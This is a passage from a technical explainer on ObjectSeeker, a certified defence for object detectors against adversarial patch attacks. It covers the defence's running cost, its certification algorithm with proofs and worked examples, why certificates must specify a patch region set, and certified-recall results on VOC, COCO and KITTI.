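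With these settings, YOLOR's average precision on clean images falls from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC and from 70.3% to 69.3% on COCO. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small loss with a lightweight version of YOLO, whose mAP on COCO fell from 0.562 to 0.557. Precision fell slightly, from 0.666 to 0.662, while recall rose from 0.515 to 0.520, as one would expect from a method that adds boxes and never removes a base box.

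### Running cost

Each image needs 4k + 1 detector runs, one for every masked image and one for the full image. That is 121 runs at k = 30 and 41 at k = 10.

The runs don't depend on each other, so several graphics processors (GPUs) can share them. In 2022, Xiang and colleagues timed the defence at k = 10 on NVIDIA RTX A4000 GPUs. An image resized to 1280 pixels took 770.6 ms on one GPU and 117.4 ms on eight. Reducing the images to 640 pixels cut the time on eight GPUs to about 40 ms, or 25 frames per second. Certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but at 320 pixels it dropped to 41.2%. The default of k = 30 needs about three times as many runs, so eight GPUs would probably take around 120 ms per 640-pixel image.

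*ObjectSeeker* was much slower in tests on a single GPU. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports that it took about 1.4 seconds per image with YOLOv8 and between 3.6 and 5.0 seconds with four other detectors, on one RTX 3090. Wu and colleagues measured its running time at 96.6 times that of the undefended detector, which they report processes 66.9 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles. At the same ratio, *ObjectSeeker* would need about 1.4 seconds per frame on the Jetson, and a car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres in that time. Wu and colleagues' own defence combines ten randomly varied detectors and takes 13.1 times as long as one detector, but it provides no certificate.

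Using fewer lines saves time but reduces robustness. With less than about 20 times the plain detector's computation, *ObjectSeeker* certifies fewer objects than DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence by Xiang and Mittal that needs about twice the plain detector's computation. DetectorGuard raises an alarm when it detects a possible attack but does not recover the hidden object. Xiang and colleagues suggest running *ObjectSeeker* on only some frames of a live video, or on recorded footage, where speed matters less.

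Later work has reduced the computation that masking requires for image classifiers. Lyu and colleagues use a single round of masking, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas in *PatchCleanser* it grows with the square. This improvement doesn't carry over to *ObjectSeeker*, which already needed only one round.

Combining the masks in pairs to cover a second patch raises the number of detector runs per image from 41 to 531 at k = 10, which is far too many for live video on ordinary hardware. The 40 masks form 1,600 ordered pairs, but many of these are duplicates or hide the whole image. The visible area is always a rectangle bounded by lines or image edges, and two masks can produce only 530 different ones, to which the defence adds the full image. However many patches there are, a defender who skips duplicates never needs more than 4,356 runs at k = 10, because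 that is the total number of such rectangles, including the full image. Zheng and colleagues therefore overstate the growth for such a defender when they describe it as exponential in the number of patches.

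## How robustness is certified against one stated set of patches

The masks in *ObjectSeeker* remove most patches, and its pruning stops an attacker from deleting a good box without leaving another in its place. The defence may still miss a particular pedestrian, because the detector may not recognise her from the part that the masks leave visible. Xiang and colleagues therefore use a second procedure, Algorithm 2, which takes one labelled object and one patch region set R and tries to prove that no attack in R can hide the object.

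### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee uses IoA with the ground-truth box b_gt first, so IoA(b_gt, b′) is the share of the object that an output box b′ covers. The defence is certifiably IoA-robust for the object if, for every attacked image that R permits, the output contains at least one box b′ with

IoA(b_gt, b′) > T.

Whoever evaluates the defence chooses the certification threshold T, which lies between 0 and 1. Because the inequality is strict, T = 0 still requires a box with the right label that overlaps the object at least slightly. T = 0.2 requires one such box to cover more than a fifth of the object.

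The right value of T depends on the application. Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 could be enough for counting objects or recognising traffic signs, while a robot that steers between large obstacles might need a higher value. They use T = 0 by default, which allows a comparison with the guarantee in *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) that their earlier defence either detects part of the object or raises an alarm.

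Because IoA doesn't penalise oversized boxes, a program that output one image-sized box per class for every image would be perfectly IoA-robust. But it would score very badly on clean images, where the usual IoU criterion applies.

The same trick can make a defence that raises alarms IoA-robust, by replacing each alarm with a set of image-sized boxes. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of guarantee are equivalent for certification. In practice, *ObjectSeeker* has the advantage that its boxes usually give some information about the object's location, but an IoA certificate doesn't guarantee this.

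### What each procedure needs to know

| Input | Inference (Algorithm 1) | Certification (Algorithm 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Image | any image, attacked or not | a clean image |
| True box and label of the object, b_gt | no | yes |
| Patch region set, R | no | yes |
| Certification threshold, T | no | yes |
| Detector, masks, γ_m and τ | yes | yes, with the same values |
| Confidence threshold for base boxes, γ_b | yes | no |

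Certification requires the true box to measure how much of the object a detection covers, and a clean image to determine what the detector would find without the patch. An image seen in deployment may already contain a patch, so it can't simply replace the clean one.

The base-box threshold γ_b drops out because Algorithm 2 never runs the detector on the full image. It assumes that the attacker controls every base box, so there is no point in checking what those boxes would be without an attack. (The threshold still has an indirect effect, since γ_m depends on it.)

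This differs from the check in *DetectorGuard*, which first tests whether the defence detects the object correctly on the clean image and issues no certificate if it doesn't. *ObjectSeeker* can still certify an object that the detector misses in the full image, if the detector finds it in the right masked images. The certificate then covers the unattacked image too, because the attacker could copy the original pixels into the patch.

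### The search for a good box

In the steps below, |b| is the area of a box and b_m \ b_gt is the part of a masked box that lies outside the object. Algorithm 2 works as follows:

1. Take a patch region r from R.
2. Select the masks that hide all of r.
3. Run the detector on the clean image under each of these masks, and keep the boxes whose confidence exceeds γ_m.
4. Look among them for a good box, meaning a box b_m with the object's label for which L > T, where L = (τ|b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt|.
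5. If there is no good box under any of the selected masks, stop and return False. Otherwise go on to the next region.
6. Return True once every region in R has passed.

One good box per region is enough, and it can come from a different mask for each region. For example, a patch on the left of a car may leave a good box around the right half, and a patch on the right may leave one around the left half.

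### Why one good box is enough

The proof follows a good box b_m from the masked image to the output. Suppose that the attacker uses region r and that mask m hides all of it. Any pixel that the mask leaves visible lies outside the patch, so it has the same value in the attacked image x′ as in the clean image x. All other pixels are black in both masked copies. Therefore

x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m,

whatever the attacker painted. In the earlier example of four grey pixels, the attacker changed (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.2, 1, 0, 0.9). A mask that leaves only the first pixel visible turns both rows into (0.2, 0, 0, 0).

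The detector receives the same input in both cases, so if certification found b_m on the clean image, inference will find it on the attacked one.

The attacker can still interfere with the pruning, using boxes from images in which the patch is visible. Xiang and colleagues call b_m pruning-safe if the output always includes a box that covers more than T of the object, whatever the other masked boxes and the base boxes are. Without trying to work out which boxes a patch could produce, they prove that every box with L > T is pruning-safe.

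The filtering step comes first. It deletes b_m only if some base box b_b with the same label covers more than a share τ of it, which is more than τ|b_m| pixels. Some of those pixels may lie outside the object, but there can't be more than |b_m \ b_gt| of them, because no more of b_m lies outside. The base box therefore covers more than

τ|b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt|

pixels of the object. Dividing by the object's area gives L, so b_b covers more than L of the object. *ObjectSeeker* outputs all base boxes, which means that b_b is in the output.

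If no base box deletes b_m, then b_m remains after filtering and covers (|b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt| of the object. This fraction is at least L because τ is at most 1.

The merging step then replaces b_m with the union of its cluster, which covers at least as much of the object as b_m did. The label stays correct because boxes with different labels have a distance of 1 and are never in the same cluster.

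In every case, the output includes a box with the right label that covers more than T of the object. Algorithm 2 returns True only when it finds a good box for each region in R, so the guarantee holds for any patch content in any of those regions. The guarantee does not cover false boxes, which the attacker may be able to add in large numbers.

### A worked example

In a 500 × 500 pixel image, a car occupies x 200–400 and y 100–300, so |b_gt| is 40,000 pixels. τ is 0.6. We assume for now that the detector recognises the car from any visible strip and draws its box exactly around that strip. The attacker places a 40 × 40 patch at the car's centre, covering x 280–320 and y 180–220.

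With k = 4, the lines are 100 pixels apart. The lines at x = 300 and y = 200 cross the patch, so neither gives a mask that removes it. Each of the other six lines gives one mask that removes the patch, but all six masks also hide the whole car. For example, the mask from the line at x = 200 leaves only the area to the left of the car visible, and the mask from the line at x = 400 leaves only the area to its right. Certification fails because there is no box to find.

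With k = 9, the lines are 50 pixels apart, and the line at x = 250 passes between the patch and the car's left edge. Masking everything to the right of it removes the patch and leaves a strip of the car 50 pixels wide and 200 high. The lines at x = 350, y = 150 and y = 250 leave strips of the same area. A box around any of these strips has 10,000 pixels, all inside the car, so

L = 0.6 × 10,000 / 40,000 = 0.15.

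This certifies the car for T = 0 but not for T = 0.2.

The strip makes up 25% of the car, but L is lower because the attacker may be able to replace the strip's box with a worse one. Suppose the patch makes the detector report a false "car" box in the full image that covers 31 of the strip's 50 columns. This false box covers 62% of the strip, which is enough to delete the strip's box, but only 15.5% of the car.

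A higher filtering threshold would force the attacker to cover more. At τ = 0.9, L rises to 0.225 and the car passes at T = 0.2 too. Xiang and colleagues also found this dependence on the VOC photographs, where lowering τ reduced the share of certified objects much more steeply at T = 0.2 than at T = 0.

A box that extends beyond the object also has a lower L. If the detector drew the strip's box 60 pixels wide, with 10 of them outside the car, L would be (0.6 × 12,000 − 2,000) / 40,000 = 0.13. Once 60% of a box lies outside the object, L is no longer positive and the box can't certify anything, because a base box could delete it without touching the object.

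So far, R has contained a single region. If the attacker can place the same patch anywhere in the image, R contains 461 × 461 = 212,521 regions. The table shows the procedure's results under the same assumption about strips.

| Position of the 40 × 40 patch | Number of positions | Lowest L at k = 4 | Lowest L at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across both x = 300 and y = 200 | 1,521 | no box | 0.15 |
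| Anywhere else | 211,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At k = 4, more than 99% of the positions leave at least half of the car visible. Algorithm 2 still returns False because the attacker can choose one of the remaining positions. At k = 9, every position passes for T = 0, so the car is certified.

That certificate doesn't extend to a larger patch. A 160 × 160 patch at the car's centre covers x 220–380 and y 120–280. At k = 9, the nearest lines outside it are x = 200, x = 400, y = 100 and y = 300, which are the edges of the car. Each mask that removes the patch therefore hides the whole car, and certification fails. Inference on this image would still use the same 36 masks and thresholds.

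At the default of k = 30, the lines are 17 pixels apart, and the one at y = 119 leaves a strip 19 pixels high above the large patch. If the detector recognises any strip, L is 0.057 and the car passes again at T = 0. That assumption is hard to believe here, because with the settings for YOLOR on VOC, the detector would have to recognise a car from its top tenth with a confidence above 0.8. The real procedure does not rely on this assumption, since it runs the detector on the masked image and uses the resulting boxes.

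Certifying against hundreds of thousands of positions need not be slow, even though Algorithm 2 runs the detector inside the loop over R. The masked image x ⊙ m is the same for every region, so the detector needs to run only once per mask, which is 36 times at k = 9. Positions that leave the same masks usable also get the same result, so they can be grouped. In the example, the 212,521 positions of the small patch fall into 361 groups.

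For two patches, Xiang and colleagues checked only one in every 2,500 possible combinations of positions, on 200 test images. Strictly, the proof covers only those combinations, a much smaller set R than the one an attacker could choose from.

### A stricter guarantee for far patches

The variant of *ObjectSeeker* that compares boxes by IoU has a similar proof with a different bound. Let B be the area that a masked box shares with the object, A the part of the object it misses and C the part of the box outside the object. If another box replaces this one, its IoU with the object is still greater than

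(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C),

where τ is 0.8 in this variant. Suppose a mask leaves the whole car visible and the detector's box has the right size but lies 20 pixels too far to the right. Then B is 36,000, A and C are 4,000 each, and the bound is 28,000 / 44,000, or about 0.64. That is enough to certify an IoU above 0.5, which rules out image-sized boxes.

For the 50-pixel strip, the formula gives only 0.2. Certifying an IoU above 0.5 requires a mask that removes the patch and leaves most of the object in view, which is why Xiang and colleagues limit this guarantee to far patches. At T = 0.5, the guarantee holds for 48.3% of the objects in VOC with YOLOR, against a square patch covering 1% of the image.

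### What a failed check means

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, distinguishes complete from incomplete verification. Both are sound, meaning they never certify an input that an attack within the threat model can break, although some methods allow a small, stated probability of error. If a complete method does not certify an input, such an attack exists. If an incomplete method does not certify it, the input may be vulnerable or the method may be too loose to prove that it is safe. The survey defines these terms for image classifiers, but they apply to detectors in the same way.

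Algorithm 2 is sound but incomplete. In the example with k = 4, certification fails because no usable mask shows any of the car. But the 40 × 40 patch covers only 4% of the car, and the detector may well recognise the rest in the full image, whatever is printed on the patch. To hide the car completely, one pattern would have to suppress it in the full image and in the ten masked images that show at least part of the patch, each of which contains at least half of the car. Algorithm 2 assumes that the attacker can produce any boxes in all eleven images, without checking whether such a pattern exists.

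The failure at k = 9 and T = 0.2 is similar. An attacker would have to delete the boxes around all four strips, using false boxes that each cover more than 60% of a strip but no more than a fifth of the car. The proof doesn't rule this out, but a 40 × 40 pixel patch probably couldn't control the detector's output so precisely.

*DetectorGuard* has a check of the same kind. Its second network uses small windows of the image to mark where objects seem to be. For each patch position, the check sets every value that the patch could influence to zero, the lowest possible value, and tests whether enough marks remain inside the true box. A real patch might not be able to push all those values to zero, so this check can also reject safe objects.

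This kind of looseness can be measured on small networks. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, certify classifiers of handwritten digits against an attacker who can change one group of four pixels by a limited amount. They replace the exact set of attacked images with a larger set that is easier to analyse. If the network withstands everything in the larger set, it also withstands the real attacks, so the check is sound. If the network fails on an image in the larger set, that image may be one the attacker could never produce.

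They tried three such sets on 100 test digits, with a network trained to resist attacks. The tightest set certified 91 digits, and each of the other two certified 70. All three checks are sound, so at least 21 of the 30 digits that each looser check rejected were safe from being mistaken for the one wrong digit under test. A low certification rate can therefore come from the check as much as from the network, though this result doesn't measure how many objects Algorithm 2 wrongly rejects.

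Complete verification is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Verification is slow even when only part of it is exact. When Nakagawa and colleagues kept the attacker's choice of pixels exact and simplified only the network, one check took about 116 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for the relaxed versions. The network had 40 hidden neurons, and the images were 5 × 5 pixels.

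Algorithm 2 avoids this problem because it doesn't analyse the network. It runs the detector on images without the patch and then analyses only boxes, so it works with any detector, however large. But it can't account for a detector's own resistance to the patch, because it never examines what the detector does when the patch is in view.

### Certified recall

Certified recall is the share of ground-truth objects in a labelled test set for which Algorithm 2 returns True. If it returns True for 90 of 200 objects, certified recall is 45%. The figure applies to one region set R and one threshold T, and it also changes with the detector's confidence threshold.

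Detectors differ in their range of confidence values, so Xiang and colleagues compare them at the same clean recall, which is the recall on unattacked images. They adjust the thresholds until clean recall reaches 80% on VOC or 60% on COCO, then measure certified recall.

Certified recall can exceed clean recall because the two measures use different criteria. On KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car, *ObjectSeeker* with YOLOR has a certified recall of 82.3% against far patches at a clean recall of 80%. Clean recall counts an object only if a box has an IoU above 0.5 with it, while a certificate at T = 0 requires only some overlap. A badly placed box around a distant pedestrian can meet the second criterion without meeting the first.

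Certified recall is otherwise strict, because an object loses its certificate if the check fails at even one position in R, as it did for the car at k = 4. Xiang and Mittal call the measure conservative because a real attacker may have access to only a few positions.

Li and colleagues point out that certification underestimates robustness, while testing with attacks overestimates it. The share of objects that the detector would still detect under every attack in R is therefore at least the certified recall and at most the recall under the strongest attack tried so far. To use both limits together, a tester has to apply the same R and the same detection criterion to each.

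Published results for *ObjectSeeker* don't yet allow us to measure how many safe objects Algorithm 2 fails to certify. In their test against one published attack, Zheng and colleagues also ran *ObjectSeeker* with the detector Faster R-CNN and measured an average precision of 71.45% for persons. The gap between that figure and a certified recall can't be used as the measure, because average precision requires an IoU above 0.5 and falls when the detector outputs false boxes, which certified recall ignores.

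## Why a certificate has to name its patches

Algorithm 2 takes the patch region set R as an input. Xiang and colleagues hold that any certification procedure must have one, because "we cannot certify robustness against an unknown/unbounded attack capability". They don't argue the point further, and "unknown" and "unbounded" need separate arguments. An attack capability is unbounded if R contains every possible patch, and unknown if there is a limit but the defender can't say what it is.

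### How a patch can make two scenes identical

For the unbounded case, suppose image x shows a street with a pedestrian and image y shows the same street without her. R contains a region that covers every pixel where the two images differ.

1. The attacker can turn x into y by painting the empty street onto the patch, so y is in A(x), the set of attacked images.
2. A certificate for the pedestrian in x covers every image in A(x), including y.
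3. A detector receives only pixels. It gives the same output for y whether y is an attacked picture of the pedestrian or an ordinary photograph of the empty street.
4. If the certificate holds, the detector therefore reports a person in the ordinary photograph too.

That is a false positive on an unattacked image. A detector that detects no one in the empty street can't have a certificate for the pedestrian against this R.

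If R has no limit, it includes a patch as large as the image, which lets the attacker turn x into any image. A single certificate would then require the detector to output a "person" box overlapping the same spot in every image. A defence that raises alarms would have to raise one for every image in which it reports no person at that spot.

The argument depends on how much evidence of the class the patch can hide, and covering the main object doesn't always hide enough. *PatchGuard* (2020), a certified defence for classifiers, was tested on 224 × 224 pixel images from ten classes. A 96 × 96 patch can cover the whole object, yet the defence certified 50.7% of the test images against it, presumably because the surroundings often reveal the class. Against a 192 × 192 patch, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

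Surroundings are less useful for detecting pedestrians, since a pavement looks much the same with or without a person on it. Xiang and colleagues therefore have good reason to exclude patches that cover the whole object.

### A detector that no patch can fool

Taken literally, the claim that patch-agnostic certification is impossible is false, because the argument doesn't hold if we accept the false positives. For example, the detector mentioned earlier outputs an image-sized box per class for every image. Its output stays the same whatever the attacker does, even with a patch over the whole image, so it has a certificate for every object at any threshold T below 1 without anyone specifying R.

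The detector would perform poorly on clean images. In the 500 × 500 pixel example, the car covers 40,000 of the 250,000 pixels, so its IoU with an image-sized box is only 0.16. On VOC, the detector would output 20 boxes for every image, and a box would count as correct only if an object of its class filled more than half of the image.

Image-sized boxes don't work if the certificate requires a high IoU, but a detector could instead output every possible box for every class. One of them would match each object exactly. For a 500 × 500 image, this takes about 16 billion boxes per class. A high IoU requirement therefore makes patch-agnostic certification impossible only if the detector must also be precise on clean images.

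Suppose that for some image y, the detector outputs no box that has the object's label and covers more than T of the object's position. Then the object has no certificate against any R that includes a region covering all the pixels in which x and y differ. An unlimited R always includes such a region, so the object can't have a certificate against every patch if the detector is precise enough to output no such box for even one image.

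Algorithm 2 would reject the image-sized boxes, even though no patch can change them. If *ObjectSeeker* used this detector, every masked box would have 250,000 pixels, 210,000 of them outside the car, so

L = (0.6 × 250,000 − 210,000) / 40,000 = −1.5.

The procedure assumes that the attacker controls all the base boxes, so it can't use the fact that this detector's output never changes. It would also return False for any detector if R included an image-sized patch, because no mask hides the whole image.

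### One certificate for many patches

In the unknown case, the patch is limited but the defender doesn't know the limit. One response is to certify against a very large R that combines squares, strips and circles of many sizes. Algorithm 2 checks one region at a time, so an object passes for a combined set exactly when it passes for each of the sets in it.

The defender doesn't have to check every patch separately, because a larger patch can reproduce any attack by a smaller one inside it. If every patch in R lies inside some patch in a second set R′, then

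A_R(x) ⊆ A_R′(x),

and a certificate against R′ also holds against R. The certificate that a circle inherits from the square around it is one example. Similarly, a defender who wants to cover all squares up to 77 pixels wide only has to check the 77-pixel ones.

A certificate against one patch covers another only if the second fits inside the first, whatever their areas. A certificate against a 77-pixel square therefore gives no guarantee against a strip 100 pixels long and 10 high.

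R also has to limit the patch's shape as well as its area. If R included all connected patches with at most 1% of the pixels, it would allow patches of up to 2,500 pixels in a 500 × 500 image. A one-pixel-wide staircase from corner to corner needs only 999, and no mask in *ObjectSeeker* removes it, so no object would pass certification.

A large R helps a defender who is unsure which of many patches to expect, but someone still has to choose which patches it includes. Adding patches to R makes the certificate harder to obtain, and once R includes a patch that erases the object, a precise detector can't be certified.

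### Reporting the largest patch

The procedure could instead find the limit itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this for attacks that change the whole image slightly. Their classifier adds random noise to the image many times, labels each noisy copy and outputs the most common label. The certification procedure returns that label together with a radius:

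radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No attack smaller than that can change the output. (Because p_A is an estimate from samples, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, at most 0.1% in most of their experiments.)

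The size of the attack is now an output, but its type is still fixed. The radius measures the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Cohen and colleagues prove that no certificate based only on the class probabilities can extend beyond that radius in any direction.

This kind of guarantee is of little use against patches. A certified radius of 1 covers changing one pixel from black to white, or 100 pixels by a tenth of the full range each. Covering a 10 × 10 patch repainted from black to white would take a radius of 10. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, only 12% of the test images had a certified radius of at least 3, the largest they tabulate.

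The radius becomes infinite only if the underlying classifier gives the same label to almost every possible input. Such a classifier is the counterpart of the detector with image-sized boxes. Even then, the procedure can't certify an infinite radius from a finite number of samples. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 noisy copies, all with the same label.

For patches, de-randomised smoothing offers something similar. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, object that its certified accuracy can't be calculated without the patch size. That is true for a single accuracy figure, but the vote margin can be solved for the patch width p instead:

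p ≤ lead / 2 − b + 1,

where b is the width of the bands. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example with 4-pixel bands, this gives the limit of 7 pixels directly, and nobody has to assume a width beforehand. The limit can't grow indefinitely, because the lead can't exceed the number of bands. Even if all 32 bands vote for "dog", p can't exceed 13.

Yang and colleagues instead estimate the patch size from the attacked image. Their defence, IBCD, begins with masks large enough to hide any patch that covers up to a quarter of the image. It runs the double-masking procedure from *PatchCleanser* to find the correct label, then repeats it with smaller and smaller masks until they no longer recover that label. The last mask size that worked becomes the estimate, and *PatchCleanser* calculates the certificate for a patch of that size.

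IBCD still assumes that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image and that the classifier is always misled if even one pixel of the patch is visible. Yang and colleagues treat such a patch as the strongest possible attack, but a weaker one could be a bigger problem for IBCD. If an attacker designs a patch that works only when most of it is visible, masks too small to hide it might still recover the correct label. The estimate would then be too low, and the certificate would not cover the patch in the image.

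In the experiments, the simulated patches satisfied the second assumption by design, and the average size estimates were too high. On ImageNet, IBCD's average estimate was 51 pixels for a 30-pixel patch and 141 for a 110-pixel patch. Certified accuracy fell from 57.9% to 53.3% for the smaller patch and from 22.0% to 9.6% for the larger one.

Reporting a single largest patch size is simple for vertical bands because only the patch's width matters. With *ObjectSeeker*, the result also depends on the patch's height and position, so patches can't be ranked on a single scale from small to large.

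### Listing the good masks before choosing R

*ObjectSeeker* allows a more complete answer than a single largest patch size. Xiang and colleagues don't describe this answer, but it follows from the pseudocode of Algorithm 2.

Whether a mask leaves a good box (one with L > T) depends on the image, the object, the detector and the thresholds, but not on the patch region r. The region only determines which masks the algorithm may use. Certification can therefore be split into two stages:

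1. Run the detector on the clean image under every mask and list the masks that leave a good box.
2. For any R, check whether each of its regions lies completely inside the area hidden by some mask on the list.

The result is the same as Algorithm 2 would give. At the default k = 30, the first stage takes 120 detector runs. The second stage only compares coordinates, so a tester can try any number of region sets without running the detector again.

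The list can also be very short, because for each of the four sides of the image it needs only the good mask that hides the most. For example, a mask that hides the right side from x = 250 hides everything that one starting at x = 300 does. At most four numbers therefore describe every patch against which the object has a certificate.

In the 500 × 500 example with k = 9, the car occupies x 200–400 and y 100–300, and we again assume that the detector recognises any visible strip of it. At T = 0, the four masks hide everything right of x = 250, left of x = 350, below y = 150 and above y = 250. A patch passes if it fits inside one of these areas. A rectangular patch fails only if it extends past the central square (x 250–350, y 150–250) on all four sides. For a patch of another shape, the same test applies to the rectangle that encloses it.

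A rectangle must be at least 102 pixels wide and 102 high to extend past the square on every side. The car therefore has a certificate against a 101-pixel square anywhere in the image. For a 102-pixel square, certification fails at only one of 159,201 positions, but that makes Algorithm 2 return False.

Anyone who reports "the largest certified patch" has to say which shapes and positions they compared, because the answer depends on them. In this example, the 102-pixel square covers 4.2% of the image. A full-width strip 101 pixels high covers 20.2% and passes at any height in the image. A patch over everything to the left of x = 350 covers 70% and also passes, because the last quarter of the car remains visible.

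If the first stage stores the highest L for each mask, the results can be used for other certification thresholds too:

| Threshold T | Rectangular patches that fail | Largest square that passes everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | those extending past the central square on all four sides | 101 pixels |
| 0.2 | those extending past the car's centre point on all four sides | 1 pixel |
| 0.4 | those overlapping the central square | none |
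| 0.5 | those overlapping the car | none |

The four numbers would probably be less symmetrical for a real detector, which may recognise a car more easily from its front than from its roof.

The split turns R from an input into an output, but the impossibility argument still applies. The list describes a limited set of patches, which never includes one that covers the whole image. To know whether an object is safe, a defender still has to compare that set with what an attacker could do. But the comparison can happen later, so if testers published the four numbers for each object, a reader could check a region set that the testers had never considered.

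### Verifying a network that has no defence

Certified defences still define their guarantees over a stated set of patches. For example, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of square regions that satisfy conditions fixed in advance, and reports a result on ImageNet for patches of 16 pixels. One might hope to avoid this by analysing an ordinary network directly, without masks or votes whose guarantees depend on the patch's dimensions.

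The digit-classifier checks by Nakagawa and colleagues come closest, because they don't go through the patch positions one by one. They divide the pixels into groups that don't overlap and let the attacker change a limited number of groups. The choice of groups is a variable in a single optimisation problem, which searches for the location and content that do the most damage. For each group g, the attack must satisfy

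‖x_g − x*_g‖ ≤ ε · G_g,

where x*_g and x_g are the group's original and changed pixels, ε is the largest change allowed, and G_g is 1 if the attacker uses the group and 0 otherwise.

The method therefore needs no list of positions, but it still needs fixed groups, a limit on how many of them the attacker may use, and a value for ε, which together define the attack set. In the main experiments, the digits are 28 × 28 pixels and the attacker may change one group of four pixels. If each group is a 2 × 2 square, there are 196 groups, but a 2 × 2 patch could occupy 729 positions. The other 533 positions overlap two or four groups, so the certificate doesn't cover them. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed division may not represent patches of arbitrary shape.

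The attack set also restricts the patch's content. For the network on which 91 of 100 digits were verified, ε was 0.1. Turning four black pixels white would be a change of length 2, which is 20 times ε.

The most successful of the larger attack sets used for faster checks is the group-lasso relaxation. It drops the yes-or-no variables G_g and limits only the sum of the changes over all groups, which can be at most nε if the attacker may use n groups. Every permitted attack satisfies this limit because it changes at most n groups by at most ε each.

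The larger set is a close fit because its formula keeps the groups. On 50 digit images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, group-lasso relaxation raised the calculated worst case by an average of 0.34% over the version that keeps the choice of groups exact. Limiting only the overall change to the image raised it by 20.76%, and letting every group change by ε raised it by 92.82%.

The result still depends on the stated attack. When Nakagawa and colleagues allowed changes to ten groups instead of one, the share of digits verified by group-lasso relaxation fell from 91% to 80%.

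Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, specify the patch even more narrowly. Their verifier, PREMAP2, analyses one region at a time. In tests on 32 × 32 images, the regions were randomly placed rectangles from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. For each region, PREMAP2 finds a set of patch contents for which the network's output is guaranteed to be correct, and estimates the set's share of all possible contents.

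The share of possible patch contents that a guarantee covers could be informative about accidental patches, such as a sunbeam on a traffic sign. It is less reassuring against an attacker, who doesn't choose the content at random. Even if the guarantee covers 99% of contents, the attacker can look for a pattern in the other 1%, or move the patch to a region that nobody has checked.

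## What one fixed defence certifies against different patches

A certificate covers only the patches in its region set R. Testing *ObjectSeeker* against a range of patches therefore requires running Algorithm 2 once for each R, with the same inference settings every time. Xiang and colleagues did this on three datasets: VOC (about 5,000 test photographs), COCO (5,000 photographs with 80 object classes) and KITTI (about 1,500 street images, with the classes car, pedestrian and cyclist). They used two ordinary detectors, YOLOR and Swin. YOLOR finds all objects in a single pass, while Swin, named after the network that extracts its image features, first proposes regions and then classifies them.

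### Results for a 1% square

The standard patch in these tests is a square covering 1% of the image's pixels. The table gives certified recall at T = 0 with the class label included, so an object counts only if, under every attack in R, at least one correctly labelled box still overlaps it. Clean recall is 80% on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO.

| Dataset | Detector | Clean AP, undefended | Clean AP, defended | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
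|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | Swin | 93.9% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO | YOLOR | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | Swin | 69.6% | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| KITTI | YOLOR | 93.2% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | Swin | 89.5% | 89.4% | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

In the first row, 58.9% of the objects are safe from every 1% square that lies far from them, whatever the attacker prints on it. Each row has three certified recalls but only one clean AP with the defence, because the deployed algorithm is the same in all three cases. The defence lowers clean AP by between 0.1 and 1.4 points. For KITTI, Xiang and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for VOC.

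The patch's location makes a large difference. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against all positions combined is the same as against over-patches alone, so it is also 18.0% against an attacker who can put the square anywhere in a VOC image. Because of the masks' design, if a patch beside an object defeats every useful mask, it will still defeat them after the attacker slides it towards the object until the two touch.

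Certified recall also depends on the confidence threshold. On VOC it rises steadily with clean recall, but on COCO it stops rising once clean recall passes 70%. This follows from the formula that links the threshold for masked boxes to γ_b, the threshold for base boxes. With the COCO settings for YOLOR (α = 0.7 and β = 0.5), the masked-box threshold falls with γ_b until γ_b reaches 0.4, then stays at 0.7. Lowering γ_b further adds only base boxes, which don't affect certification. On VOC, α and β are both 0.8, so the masked-box threshold keeps falling until γ_b reaches zero.

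### Larger and longer patches

When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the square patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall fell gradually against over-patches but barely changed against far and close patches. In de-randomised smoothing, by contrast, every extra pixel of patch width raises the vote lead that certification requires.

Because the masks extend to the edge of the image, a patch to the left of a car can grow further left and still be covered by the same mask, with the same amount of the car visible. When a patch on the car grows, covering it may require a mask whose edge lies further across the car, which leaves a narrower strip for the detector to recognise.

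The default of 30 lines doesn't favour small patches. If it did, it would lose its advantage over other values of k as the patch grew, and Xiang and colleagues did not find this. Extra lines allow a closer fit around both large and small patches.

For shape, they kept the area at 1% and changed the aspect ratio. In an image 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, this replaces the 77-pixel square with strips as long as 310 pixels and only 19 pixels across. Far-patch recall for YOLOR on VOC stayed between 58.8% and 58.9%, and close-patch recall between 46.6% and 46.7%. Over-patch recall varied a little more:

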